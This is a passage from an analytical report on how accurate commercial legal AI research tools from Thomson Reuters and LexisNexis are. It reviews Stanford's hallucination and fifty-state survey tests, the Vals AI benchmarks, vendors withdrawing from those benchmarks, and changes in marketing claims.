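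Reading the source also takes more care than Dahn implies. In another Stanford example, the Westlaw tool reported that Alaska's highest court had refused to allow certain claims for emotional harm after a misdiagnosis. The trial court had refused them, and the highest court had reversed that decision. A lawyer who opened the case and found the passage describing the refusal could have taken it as confirmation of the tool's answer.

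Dahn's classes also don't cover answers that are correct but omit something important, such as a second line of cases or a shorter deadline. Checking the citations cannot reveal an omission. He recommended a thorough research process in which lawyers also use KeyCite and the notes to statutes. That would catch many omissions, but it takes longer than opening a few links.

Before the launch, Thomson Reuters had asked lawyers whether it should release the tool or wait until it was perfect. Most said, "I want this now," and told the company they would never trust an AI answer without checking the primary sources. Dahn did not report how many lawyers the company asked or what error rate it told them to expect. The lawyers were also predicting their own behaviour, and people may check less once a tool has been right many times in a row. LexisNexis's chief technology officer, Greg Dickason, has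 the same worry. *The burden of proof*, an Economist Enterprise advertisement feature for LexisNexis, compares such users to drivers who stopped questioning their navigation apps.

Still, the lawyers' answer was reasonable, because a researcher who reads the cases anyway may gain a good deal from a quick overview and a list of places to start. Dahn also compared the tool with treatises and other secondary sources, which lawyers use without objection even though they can be well written, convincing and wrong. This is the publishers' strongest argument, and it does not depend on the 90% figure. However, it supports using the tools as a starting point, and the publishers had advertised them as a way to avoid hallucinations.

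### When checking is worth the time

Dahn wrote that even if errors fell to 1%, "100% of answers need to be checked". Magesh and colleagues had made a similar point as a criticism, because a lawyer who checks every statement and citation loses much of the time the tool was meant to save.

Both can be right, depending on how long the checking takes. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to research a question by hand, and five minutes to ask the tool and read its answer. A quick check of the cited cases takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of the wrong answers. Correcting each one it catches takes another 40 minutes. A full check, which includes a new search for anything the tool missed, takes 50 minutes and catches and corrects every error. The table uses these invented numbers to show the result for 100 questions.

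| Wrong answers | Hours saved with quick checks | Errors that remain | Hours saved with full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 53 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 58 | 0.2 | 8 |

The tool saves a lot of time with quick checks, even if 30% of its answers are wrong, but very little with full checks, whatever its error rate. If opening and reading the cited cases took 55 minutes instead of 20, the lawyer would save no time even if the tool never made a mistake.

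Which of the two checks to use depends on how much harm a missed error would do. At 10 wrong answers per 100, full checks take about 45 more hours than quick checks and prevent two errors, so they are worthwhile if a missed error would be worse than losing about 22 hours of work. At 30 wrong answers per 100 the threshold is about 6 hours, and at one wrong answer per 100 it is nearly 250. For a background memo, the quick check may be enough. For a filing deadline that could end the client's case, the full check makes sense even with a very accurate tool. Research by hand also misses things, which makes the tool somewhat more attractive than the table suggests.

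Dahn was right that lawyers must check every answer, but a lower error rate can still save them time by making a lighter check reasonable. To check more lightly, they need to know the error rate for questions like theirs, and a vendor that keeps its test results private withholds that information.

### New products and new wording

LexisNexis's second version came out about a month before the study, so the published results cannot have prompted it. Thomson Reuters' *Faculty Resources* tells law schools that Deep Research replaces AI-Assisted Research. In February 2026 LexisNexis replaced Lexis+ AI with Lexis+ with Protégé and began calling the old product its "first-generation AI experience", according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Launches Lexis+ with Protégé, Replacing Lexis+ AI* (2026). LexisNexis told LawNext that this was more than a new name, although its website says it "renamed" Lexis+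 AI.

LexisNexis later added markers that flag any citation it cannot verify against its own sources, whether an AI tool or a lawyer wrote it, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé, Adding Agentic Skills* (2026). The markers should help catch invented cases, but a real case may still not support the sentence it follows.

LexisNexis's advertising has changed more gradually. In a June 2024 post, the company reused a sentence from an earlier article but replaced "hallucination-free" with "authority-backed", while keeping the old phrase elsewhere. It still promised hallucination-free citations on an international product page, *Lexis+ AI*, in October 2025. In October 2026, the American page for its current product, *Lexis+ with Protégé*, did not include the phrase.

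| Date | LexisNexis's wording |
|---|---|
| By May 2024 | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" |
| June 2024 | "100% authority-backed linked legal citations" |
| October 2025 (international) | "hallucination-free linked legal citations" |
| October 2026 (United States) | Results are "verified and traceable" |

Thomson Reuters had warned of occasional inaccuracies since the launch, so its product notice was not a response to the study. Its later claims are either conditional or about its editors' work. In *How trustworthy content transforms legal deep research*, the company says that AI research is trustworthy "when it's grounded in verified content and shows its work". On its *Westlaw Advantage* product page, it promises "unmatched accuracy and depth" in the legal content that its editors maintain.

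The new wording is more careful, but it isn't evidence that the answers have improved. They probably have, because the publishers can now use much stronger language models. The Stanford team could measure the improvement by asking the new versions its unpublished questions and comparing the answers with the old ones.

The publishers' interest in benchmarks has also led to more internal than outside testing. Dahn wrote in August 2024 that Thomson Reuters was involved in two consortium efforts. The following February, Thomson Reuters (2025) advised customers who ran their own tests to use many questions and not to rely on trick questions. The advice is sound, but few law firms could afford to follow it. Neither publisher opted into an outside benchmark of legal research tools in October 2025, and Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*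 (2025) reports that they gave no reason.

Thomson Reuters has instead built its own benchmark, CoCoBench, with hundreds of tasks written by lawyers. In May 2026 the company said it was making CoCoBench "more visible externally" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). That July it published scores for its own language model, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026). Those scores compare language models, so they do not measure how often a Westlaw subscriber receives a wrong answer.

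Thomson Reuters now describes failure in much more demanding terms. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) gave examples of errors that simple pass-or-fail scoring can hide. One was citing a real authority that does not support the statement attached to it, which the Stanford team had counted as a hallucination. Another was omitting an important issue, an error that Dahn had not included in his three classes.

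## The 2026 test of AI surveys of state law

A company with staff across the United States has to follow different unemployment benefit rules in each state. Its lawyers may need a fifty-state survey, a table summarizing each state's statutes and regulations on one question. By 2025 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both sold AI tools that produced such surveys in minutes. Researchers at Stanford then compared the tools' answers with a survey that government lawyers had compiled by hand.

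### Why lawyers pay for surveys

Lawyers use surveys to plan lawsuits, check compliance and advise clients on business decisions, according to Thomson Reuters' *Use Jurisdictional Surveys*. The work is slow because states use different words for the same thing. A lawyer who searches for the wrong term may miss a statute directly on point, as Legal Current, a Thomson Reuters news site, explained when the company introduced an earlier survey tool. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) cites an estimate that a thorough manual survey might take three months.

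Lexis and Westlaw offer an older solution, ready-made surveys on hundreds of topics. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) tells researchers that these surveys can save "an inordinate amount of time". The AI tools are meant for questions that nobody has surveyed yet.

Thomson Reuters (2024) said that its new AI Jurisdictional Surveys and another new feature would give customers more confidence that their research was "accurate, thorough, and complete". LexisNexis' *Cut Multi-State Legal Research from Weeks to Minutes with Lexis+ AI* (2025) promises "validated results". It addresses the reliability of the AI summaries without giving an error rate, saying that each summary links to the legal text, so a lawyer can check it with one click. A state that the tool has wrongly left out of the table has no link to check.

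### The questions and the answer key

Hariri and Ho built a benchmark called LaborBench from the US Department of Labor's published comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. About half a dozen of the department's lawyers spend roughly six months on the 200-page comparison. Hariri and Ho turned its tables into questions, such as whether a state lets people have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

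*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the survey tool in Lexis+ AI on 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions. There were 40 types of question, each repeated for many states. The paper also tested the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a system developed at Stanford.

Hariri and Ho had tested ordinary RAG systems, which gave the language model at most five sections of law for each question. STARA instead divides a state's code into provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references that each one depends on. A language model then evaluates every provision that passes a keyword filter. This takes much more computing, but a relevant provision doesn't have to rank among the top five to be evaluated.

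### The results

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" answers that the tool finds. A tool can get perfect recall by always answering "yes", at the expense of precision. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

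For Lexis+ AI this gives 2 × 0.69 × 0.29 / 0.98, or 0.41. For Westlaw it gives 2 × 0.50 × 0.91 / 1.41, or about 0.65. The paper reports 0.64, presumably calculated from unrounded figures.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Always "yes" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RAG | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
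| STARA | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| STARA, after corrections to the key | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The two products had similar accuracy, but Westlaw listed too many states and Lexis+ AI too few. Suppose 20 of the 50 states have a certain rule. At these rates, Westlaw would list about 36 states, of which 18 have the rule, and would miss two that have it. Lexis+ AI would list eight or nine, of which about six have the rule, and would miss 14.

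Westlaw's list would be more useful to a lawyer who reads every cited statute, because the lawyer would find the false entries. But with 36 states to check, the tool would have saved little work. The Lexis+ AI list would be quick to check and would look reliable, since most of its entries are right, but the lawyer might never learn about the other 14 states.

The always-"yes" baseline has a higher F1 score than both products, which makes them look very bad. However, that score is 0.67 in the table but 0.73 in the text. The accuracy of ordinary RAG also differs, at 70% in the abstract but 66% in the table. The table's RAG row is described as the best system that Hariri and Ho tested, but its numbers match the average of their RAG systems. Their best one reached about 72%.

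An accuracy of 0.50 for always answering "yes" means that half the correct answers are "yes", but the error counts suggest a smaller share. Westlaw gave 596 false "yes" answers. If half of its "yes" answers were false, it also gave about 596 correct ones. If those were 91% of the questions whose correct answer is "yes", there were about 655 such questions, or 40% of the total. The same calculation for Lexis+ AI gives 45%. Always answering "yes" would then have an F1 of about 0.57 to 0.62, slightly below Westlaw's. Always answering "no" would be right 55% to 60% of the time, about as often as Westlaw and not much less often than Lexis+ AI. The exact baseline is uncertain, but neither product was much more accurate than always giving the same answer.

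### The food stamp question

One of the 40 question types asked whether a state's law allows it to recover food stamp overpayments from the recipient's unemployment benefits. Alabama's law does, and STARA and Westlaw both found the statute, but Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list.

Alaska's law does not, but Westlaw answered "TRUE" and cited four provisions:

| Provision Westlaw cited | What it covers |
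|---|---|
| A statute on deductions | Taking child support out of unemployment benefits |
| A statute on agreements with other states | Combining wages that a worker earned in different states |
| A statute on improper payments | Recovering overpaid unemployment benefits |
| A food stamp regulation | Collecting food stamp debts within the food stamp programme |

None of the four provisions lets the state deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but together they look like support for the answer because each concerns benefits, deductions or debts. The answer stated that the first statute was about child support but still cited it as a sign that Alaska could make other deductions. A lawyer would have to read all four provisions to find the mistake.

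Of the 21 "yes" answers Westlaw gave to this question that were not in the department's compilation, only one was right. Lexis+ AI named only three states, all correct according to Afane and colleagues. The extract they print has entries for Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont. The New Hampshire entry cites a law about people starting their own businesses and states that the law does not address food stamp debts. If New Hampshire was one of the three, the answer for that state was correct but misgrounded, which a yes-or-no score cannot show.

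STARA gave two "yes" answers that were not in the compilation. West Virginia's statute does allow the deduction, and the department's lawyers had missed it. Michigan's statute only allows the state to share information with the federal department that runs the programme.

Some of Westlaw's other answers contained invented details. One question was whether Tennessee employers could lower their unemployment tax rate by making voluntary payments. Westlaw's answer was that they could, within 120 days of the start of the rate year, and that the payments were generally non-refundable. The section cited in the answer does not mention voluntary payments or a deadline. An employer's lawyer could easily have believed this answer, because an invented rule would not usually include a deadline.

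### One question, two answers

Lexis+ AI can survey all states at once or answer for up to three chosen states. The researchers compared the two modes by asking whether unemployment insurance excludes elected officials, members of the National Guard, or people in policymaking and advisory jobs. They asked about each group in eight states, for a total of 24 questions.

Lexis+ AI changed its answer on 12 of the 24, including seven of the eight on the National Guard. Its accuracy rose from 66% in survey mode to 83% in three-state mode, so about eight of the changes corrected a wrong answer and four replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The sample is small, and elsewhere the team found that the two modes had comparable overall accuracy. But a lawyer who ran only the full survey would have had no sign that a narrower search would produce different answers.

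Westlaw was perfectly consistent because it answered "yes" to all 24 questions in both modes. Seven of those answers were wrong.

### How far to trust the comparison

Afane and colleagues acknowledge that some of them worked on STARA, the winning system. Daniel Ho, who also took part in the 2024 Stanford test, is an author of the paper that introduced STARA, *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025). Another member of the team, Derek Ouyang, is an author of a policy brief about it, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025). STARA is in closed beta for policymakers and researchers, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the team wasn't promoting a product sold to law firms, but it still had a reputation at stake.

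The team reviewed 181 "yes" answers from STARA that the answer key marked wrong. It decided that 135 of them were right and that the government lawyers had overlooked the provisions. For example, the department had listed financial hardship as California's only reason for letting people keep overpaid benefits, but the statute gives others. These corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The team did not review the commercial products' apparent errors because Westlaw had too many to check. The fair comparison is therefore between Westlaw's 58%, Lexis+ AI's 64% and STARA's uncorrected 83%.

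The corrections would probably not have closed the gap. If Westlaw had answered "yes" to all 135 of the corrected questions, its accuracy would rise by eight points, to about 66%. Lexis+ AI gave 97 false "yes" answers, about 6% of the questions, so it could gain at most six points, and it would lose points if it had answered "no" to most of the 135. There may also be mistakes in the answer key that could be found only by checking Westlaw's answers. The researchers checked 84 of Westlaw's apparent false "yes" answers, on five types of question, and found 11 correct. At that rate, a full review would add about five points to Westlaw's score.

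Westlaw's test was also harder because its tool accepted only 300 characters, against 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that accompanied each question. On farm workers, STARA and Lexis+ AI received more than 1,500 characters defining farm labour and the federal rule, while Westlaw received two or three sentences. In one pair of sample prompts in the paper, the prompt for STARA and Lexis+ AI is about drug and alcohol provisions, while the one for Westlaw is about gross misconduct and earlier employers. This may be only a mistake in the appendix, but if the team used that prompt, it marked Westlaw's answers against the wrong question.

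The researchers also wrote their Westlaw prompts as commands, such as "Return TRUE or FALSE". Thomson Reuters' *Skill*, a help page for the tool, advises users to avoid commands and background facts and to use words they would expect to find in a statute. The company had described the tool as one that finds relevant statutory language. Such a tool will tend to return something for every state, and when it is told to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", it can wrongly answer "TRUE" because of a loosely related statute. The prompt does not excuse the answers on Alaska and Tennessee, however, which misstated the law.

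STARA and the ordinary RAG systems also had an advantage, because the researchers restricted their searches to unemployment insurance law. The commercial tools sometimes cited laws on job discrimination or workers' compensation instead. The answer key dates from 2023, so a tool would lose a point for reporting a rule that a state had adopted since then. The results cover one unusually intricate field of law, and the products may do better or worse in others.

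Afane and colleagues were less careful in quoting some of the marketing they criticised. They present a promise to "save hours or even days" as advertising for Westlaw's AI surveys, but it comes from Thomson Reuters' *50 State Surveys*, a page about ready-made surveys that the company updates once a year. They also quote a boast about a "secret sauce" from an article on a tool for Westlaw Edge, the version of Westlaw that Thomson Reuters (2019) was promoting years before the company added generative AI.

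Neither publisher appears to have replied to the study in public, although both answered the Stanford researchers within days in 2024. Thomson Reuters could have raised several of the objections above. LexisNexis could have said that the results were out of date, because it had replaced Lexis+ AI a few weeks before the paper appeared at a March 2026 conference.

A librarian's trial of the newer Lexis product suggests that large differences between the tools remained. UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) describes asking both publishers' AI tools for a survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a ground for suing someone over extreme conduct. The Lexis tool reported finding no statutes or regulations for most states. Westlaw's AI tool returned results for more states, and Westlaw's older survey tool, which uses an index of related terms rather than generative AI, returned results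 for all fifty. This was only one prompt, and because courts created much of the law on this subject, it may often have been correct to report no statutes or regulations. The librarian could not tell from the results alone which tool was most accurate.

### Minutes or hours

STARA took about 3.3 hours to survey fifty states on one question, or about 50 minutes when it ran four tasks at once. The commercial products compete on being much faster. LexisNexis promises a survey in "minutes", and vLex's *50 State Survey*, a guide to a rival product, promises answers "in minutes, not weeks".

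A buyer can time a survey during a demonstration, but someone would have to do the survey by hand to count the missing states. This gives vendors a reason to favour speed, even though most lawyers could wait. An hour is still quick for a job that used to take weeks, and LexisNexis advertises that its surveys run in the background while the lawyer does something else. Longer processing also raises the vendor's computing costs per survey, and a flat subscription brings in no extra money to pay for it.

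Afane and colleagues concluded that Lexis+ AI had sacrificed completeness for speed. That would explain its low recall, but they could not see how the product worked, so they could not rule out other causes. Speed is a less obvious explanation for Westlaw's errors, because its tool found 91% of the true "yes" answers in minutes. Its main weakness was judging whether the statutes it found answered the question.

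STARA's extra time does not account for all of its lead either. The researchers wrote a separate keyword filter for each group of five question types, listing phrases that a relevant statute was likely to contain. An ordinary subscriber would need to know the subject well to do that. The filters could also exclude relevant law. STARA missed 69 true "yes" answers, 24 of them on two question types where the states' wording varied widely.

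### Eight RAG systems with known parts

Vendors rarely reveal which search method and language model they combine, so outsiders cannot tell which one causes an error. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) examined eight systems whose parts were known, none of them a commercial legal product. Each combined a search method, either BM25 (which matches words) or E5 (which compares meanings), with one of four language models: GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B or Mixtral-8x7B. The 317 questions came from a benchmark that the same researchers had released earlier and concerned the European Union's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code.

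Das and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one contradicted or unsupported claim. The rates ranged from 8% to 48%, and the search method made a large difference. With BM25, GPT-5 hallucinated in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% on the civil code. With E5, those rates were 36% and 22%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because, for several systems, the paper reports more answers with contradicted claims than answers with contradicted or unsupported claims, which is impossible under its definitions.

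The researchers then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions from an outside legal expert. They concluded that the main trends held, and the Llama systems still tended to do badly. But GPT-5 with BM25, the best system on the original civil code questions, hallucinated in 34% of its answers to the new questions on the code and tied for second worst. GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest rate, at 8.5%. A vendor that tested several designs on a single set of questions could choose the wrong one in good faith and advertise an error rate far too low for the questions its customers ask.

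## Vals AI benchmarks and the vendors that stayed out

By February 2025 a law firm could choose from more than 80 AI legal assistants, many with similar functions, according to Vals AI's *Industry Reports*. Only the largest firms had the resources to try several side by side, and even they were tiring of it. Vals AI, an American start-up that tests AI systems on professional work, offered to run one comparison that all firms could use. Unlike the Stanford researchers, it tested only products whose vendors agreed to take part, and it let vendors withdraw after seeing their scores.

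### Who runs the tests and who pays

Rayan Krishnan and Langston Nashold, who both studied computer science at Stanford, founded Vals AI. The company sells evaluation tools to AI labs and businesses, according to Simplify's company profile, *Vals AI*. Its public reports help to advertise these tools. Both of its reports on legal products disclose that at least one of the vendors tested was a customer, but they don't identify any. Legaltech Hub, a research company that helped design the first study, also serves both buyers and vendors, according to LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study*.

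These ties give Vals a reason not to offend vendors, whose consent it also needs for its next study, but they do not show that any score is wrong. Parts of the first report read like endorsements, such as the statement that "Firms and institutions will see value in adopting Harvey". Harvey is a legal AI start-up whose product did well.

Vals also raised $40 million from investors in August 2026, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that valued it at $400 million, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Sacra's *Vals AI* lists Bloomberg Beta among the earlier investors. Bloomberg Beta is the venture fund of Bloomberg, whose legal research service competes with Lexis and Westlaw.

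Andreessen Horowitz's partners argued in *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) that AI needs an independent scorekeeper, as credit markets needed Moody's and S&P. The comparison also points to a risk, because those agencies earn most of their rating fees from the companies whose debt they rate. They gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008.

### How vendors join and withdraw

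Vendors use Vals AI's *Vendor Interest form* to volunteer and choose which skills to compete on. Vals keeps the questions secret so nobody can prepare for them. Before publication, a vendor may withdraw from a single task or from the whole study. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking* reported that vendors could withdraw after seeing their results, but that Vals would make the withdrawal public.

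A vendor can hide a bad score by withdrawing from a study unless the withdrawal is made public. Vals named the vendors that withdrew from the first study, but in its second report it said only that vendors that had earlier signed up for legal research "chose not to be included".

Withdrawals also affect the published average. If five products score 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60, and the two lowest withdraw, the average rises from 70 to 75.

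### The February 2025 study

The first study tested products on seven tasks: extracting clauses from documents, answering questions about documents, summarising them, analysing court transcripts, putting events in order, marking up contracts (redlining), and searching EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. In most tasks the product received the documents it needed, so the study did not test whether it could find the law. Vals postponed legal research to a separate study.

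Law firms wrote the questions and model answers. Cognia, a legal services company, recruited independent lawyers to answer the same questions without AI, and did not tell them they were taking part in a benchmark. A language model graded every response against a checklist, because Vals estimated that grading by hand would take one person more than 400 hours.

| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | Vincent AI (vLex) | Harvey Assistant | Oliver (Vecflow) |
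|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Document questions | 70.1% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| Summaries | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Redlining | 79.7% | – | 53.6% | 65.0% | – |
| Transcript analysis | 53.7% | – | 64.8% | 77.8% | – |
| Chronologies | 80.2% | 78.0% | withdrew | 80.2% | 66.9% |
| EDGAR research | 70.1% | – | – | withdrew | 55.2% |

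Elsewhere the report gives Harvey's redlining score as 59.4%, which is also below the lawyers' score. This figure is probably the correct one, because it equals 41 of the task's 69 checks and no whole number of checks gives 65.0%.

Some of the other gaps are also small. Vincent AI beat the lawyers on document questions by 56 checks to 54. The lawyers often lost points for brevity. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach, they correctly said it could, but didn't mention the period for fixing the breach, which applied in some circumstances. All four products mentioned it. This detail belonged on the checklist because a client might have needed it, but the lawyers had no client to tell them how much to write.

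LexisNexis is missing from the table because it withdrew from three tasks (extraction, summaries and document questions) after Vals had written the report. It told Artificial Lawyer that an upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). An upgrade can make a score out of date, but not inaccurate for the version customers had been using.

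Letting vendors choose their tasks also made the averages misleading. CoCounsel averaged 79.5% on its four tasks and Harvey 77.5% on its six, but Harvey averaged 80.6% on the same four tasks as CoCounsel. The report warned that the averages were not comparable, yet Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025), a page about that product alone, lists "Highest average performance" among its key strengths. On EDGAR research, the report called Oliver the "best-performing, and only, product", though it scored 15 points below the lawyers.

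vLex announced that Vincent AI had met or surpassed the lawyers in four of five tasks, according to Legal IT Insider's *vLex and Vecflow give their key takeaways on Vals AI GenAI benchmarking*. It had surpassed them in three. The fourth was presumably data extraction, where it was two points behind, within the margin of error. Counting five tasks also left out the chronologies, from which vLex had withdrawn.

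### The October 2025 study of legal research

The *Vals Legal AI Report* (*VLAIR*, 2025) is closer in subject to the Stanford test. Six large law firms supplied questions of the kind their lawyers ask. One was Paul Weiss, whose own long trial of an AI product had been inconclusive. Vals collected 200 questions on US law, with the firms' answers and sources, and later discarded one question because it contained a mistake.

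Three legal start-ups, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, agreed to take part, as did OpenAI with ChatGPT. Vals sent the questions to each product in July 2025. A US law firm provided lawyers experienced in legal research to answer the same questions. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. They averaged about 23 minutes per question, according to LawNext.

Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people scored each answer, and a third checked any score of zero.

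| Criterion | Weight | What earned full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | A correct answer with no misreadings or factual errors and only minor omissions |
| Authoritativeness | 40% | Relevant and valid citations, including those in the law firm's answer |
| Appropriateness | 10% | Clear text that a lawyer could send to a colleague or client |

These weights make the overall score hard to interpret. A well-written answer that cited the right statute but misread it could earn nothing for accuracy and still score 50%, while an otherwise perfect answer without citations would score 60%. The accuracy score is more informative, but it includes partial credit. Graders gave each answer between 0 and 3 points for accuracy, so a tool would score 80% if it earned full marks on 80 of 100 questions and none on the rest, or if it earned full marks on 40 and two points each on the other 60 for being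 right with minor errors. Stanford's accuracy rates are not comparable, because its scoring gave no partial credit.

| | Overall score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 78% | 81% |
| Alexi | 77% | 80% |
| Midpage | 76% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 74% | 80% |
| Lawyers | 69% | 71% |

The overall scores come from *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* and the accuracy scores from LawNext. All four products scored within four points of each other, and with about 200 questions, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

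The legal products had better sources, averaging 76% for authoritativeness against ChatGPT's 70%. ChatGPT's sources were better only on questions that needed the latest information, which it could find on the open web. But ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products on five of the ten types of question and tied with them on another. It was also the only product that did no worse on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction, where scores fell by an average of 14 points.

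The only question that called for a fifty-state survey was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi relied on an incomplete summary in a secondary source. The lawyers and ChatGPT gave substantially correct answers but cited poor sources. Vals AI thought a tool designed for such surveys would do much better, but the Stanford test of the two publishers' survey tools gives little support for that.

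Lawyers had an advantage when a question depended on context. One question was whether a California law gives buyers a remedy if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers understood that this was about securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if it were about real estate. The products did better on whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, where they scored at least 80%. The lawyers scored 18% because they cited the general rule and a single decision without explaining the exceptions.

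Vals reported that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. Those figures would give the products an average lead of about 21 points, but their lead in the overall scores is only about 7. The report does not explain the difference, so the 31-point figure is not a reliable measure of how far the products outperformed the lawyers.

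It is also unclear how well the lawyers' work represents careful legal research. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* pointed out that they apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to ask for more. Even so, many real questions get no more than 23 minutes of a lawyer's time.

### The missing publishers

The study did not include Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis or vLex, which run the three largest AI legal research platforms. Harvey was also absent, but it was new to legal research. It had integrated with LexisNexis only that June, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

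Vals had invited the most widely used vendors. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawNext that they had not opted in and gave no reason. In February, LexisNexis had withdrawn from every task except legal research, so it was then still a candidate for the research study. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

Artificial Lawyer reported that at least one "big player" had taken part and then decided not to publish its results. It did not name the company. vLex's account would fit that description, but the company could have been another vendor.

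Some vendors had complained that a study's scores were no longer meaningful by the time it appeared. Vals published this one three months after collecting the answers, and a product can change a good deal in that time. The delay makes the scores less useful to a buyer who wants to know how good a product is today, but it affected every participant equally. It also does not explain why LexisNexis stayed out in July 2025, when it could have submitted the upgraded product it had said the first study missed.

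The objection to the choice of questions was weaker for the Vals test than for the Stanford test, because law firms had chosen the Vals questions to reflect ordinary work. Vals acknowledged that it sent each question as a single prompt, without follow-up questions or special workflows. Those conditions may put a large platform at a greater disadvantage than a simple one. But lawyers buy research products to answer research questions, and the three start-ups accepted the same conditions.

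### Whether silence cost anything

Under the unraveling argument, buyers should have assumed the worst about the absent products. Conditions suited the argument better than usual. An outsider had checked the scores, so vendors could not invent them. LexisNexis could hardly claim in February that it had no result to disclose. Thomson Reuters had no Vals score for research in October, but it had already told customers that it measured the accuracy of its Westlaw tool internally.

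Suppose a publisher's tool would score 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but its subscribers assume 85% when no score is published. Publishing the score would hurt the company, so a vendor with a strong reputation has reason to stay out, but only if enough customers don't take its silence as a sign that it has something to hide. Artificial Lawyer similarly argued that the larger brands had more to lose from falling even 1% short of a competitor.

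The press and at least one rival did draw that inference. Legal IT Insider expected people to read LexisNexis's withdrawal in February, "rightly or wrongly", as "a fairly damning indictment of its results". A comparison page by Vaquill, which sells a competing research tool, lists Westlaw as "Declined", Lexis as "Withdrew" and Vaquill itself as "Not tested by Vals" beside the Vals benchmark. Neither reaction shows how subscribers behaved. Finding out whether law firms punished the publishers would require comparing renewals and prices before and after the two reports, and the publishers hold those figures.

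### How participants advertised their results

Alexi (2025) published its result on 16 October under the heading "Independent Benchmark Validates Alexi's Performance" and reminded readers that "many chose not to be tested". Competition worked here much as disclosure theory predicts, with a small company using an outside test to draw attention to the fact that its larger rivals had not been tested.

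Alexi reported the details more selectively. It compared its 80% accuracy with the lawyers' 71% but did not mention that ChatGPT had also scored 80%. It also said that ChatGPT failed to respond four times as often as Alexi did. That ratio comes from eight questions for ChatGPT and two for Alexi, and the eight include some that ChatGPT answered from its general knowledge after saying it could not find the document.

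Alexi also claimed 79% accuracy on questions about a single jurisdiction. If its overall accuracy was 80%, it must have done better on the questions about several jurisdictions, but Vals found that every product except ChatGPT did worse on those. The 79% may be a weighted score that Alexi mislabelled as accuracy.

Thomson Reuters also advertised its results from the February study. It tells buyers that independent benchmarking "enables clear vendor comparison" and cites CoCounsel's performance as an example. It did not provide the same comparison for Westlaw's research tool, which competes more directly with Lexis.

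Krishnan told Artificial Lawyer that a benchmark motivates vendors because they "will all wonder how they stack up". That is plausible, but the two reports cannot show whether any vendor improved, because no product appears in both.

### What permission buys

Asking for vendors' consent has practical advantages. Vendors let Vals submit questions automatically and helped check that the connection worked. In the first study, collecting all the responses by hand would have taken about 100 hours. The Stanford team had no such help, and LexisNexis's terms barred it from automated queries.

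But vendors can also end their cooperation. Vals discarded one question because it referred to the wrong jurisdiction. It found the mistake only after the vendors had ended its access to their products, so it could not ask a corrected version. Three of the four AI products and the lawyers had identified the mistake and answered under the right law.

In February 2025 the Southern California Association of Law Libraries held an "AI Smackdown" comparing vLex, Westlaw and LexisNexis, all of which stayed out of the Vals research study. Artificial Lawyer (2025) reported that vLex did well. vLex withdrew from the Vals study later that year, so doing well in one comparison was evidently not enough to make it accept a published score from another.

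### Benchmarks that vendors run themselves

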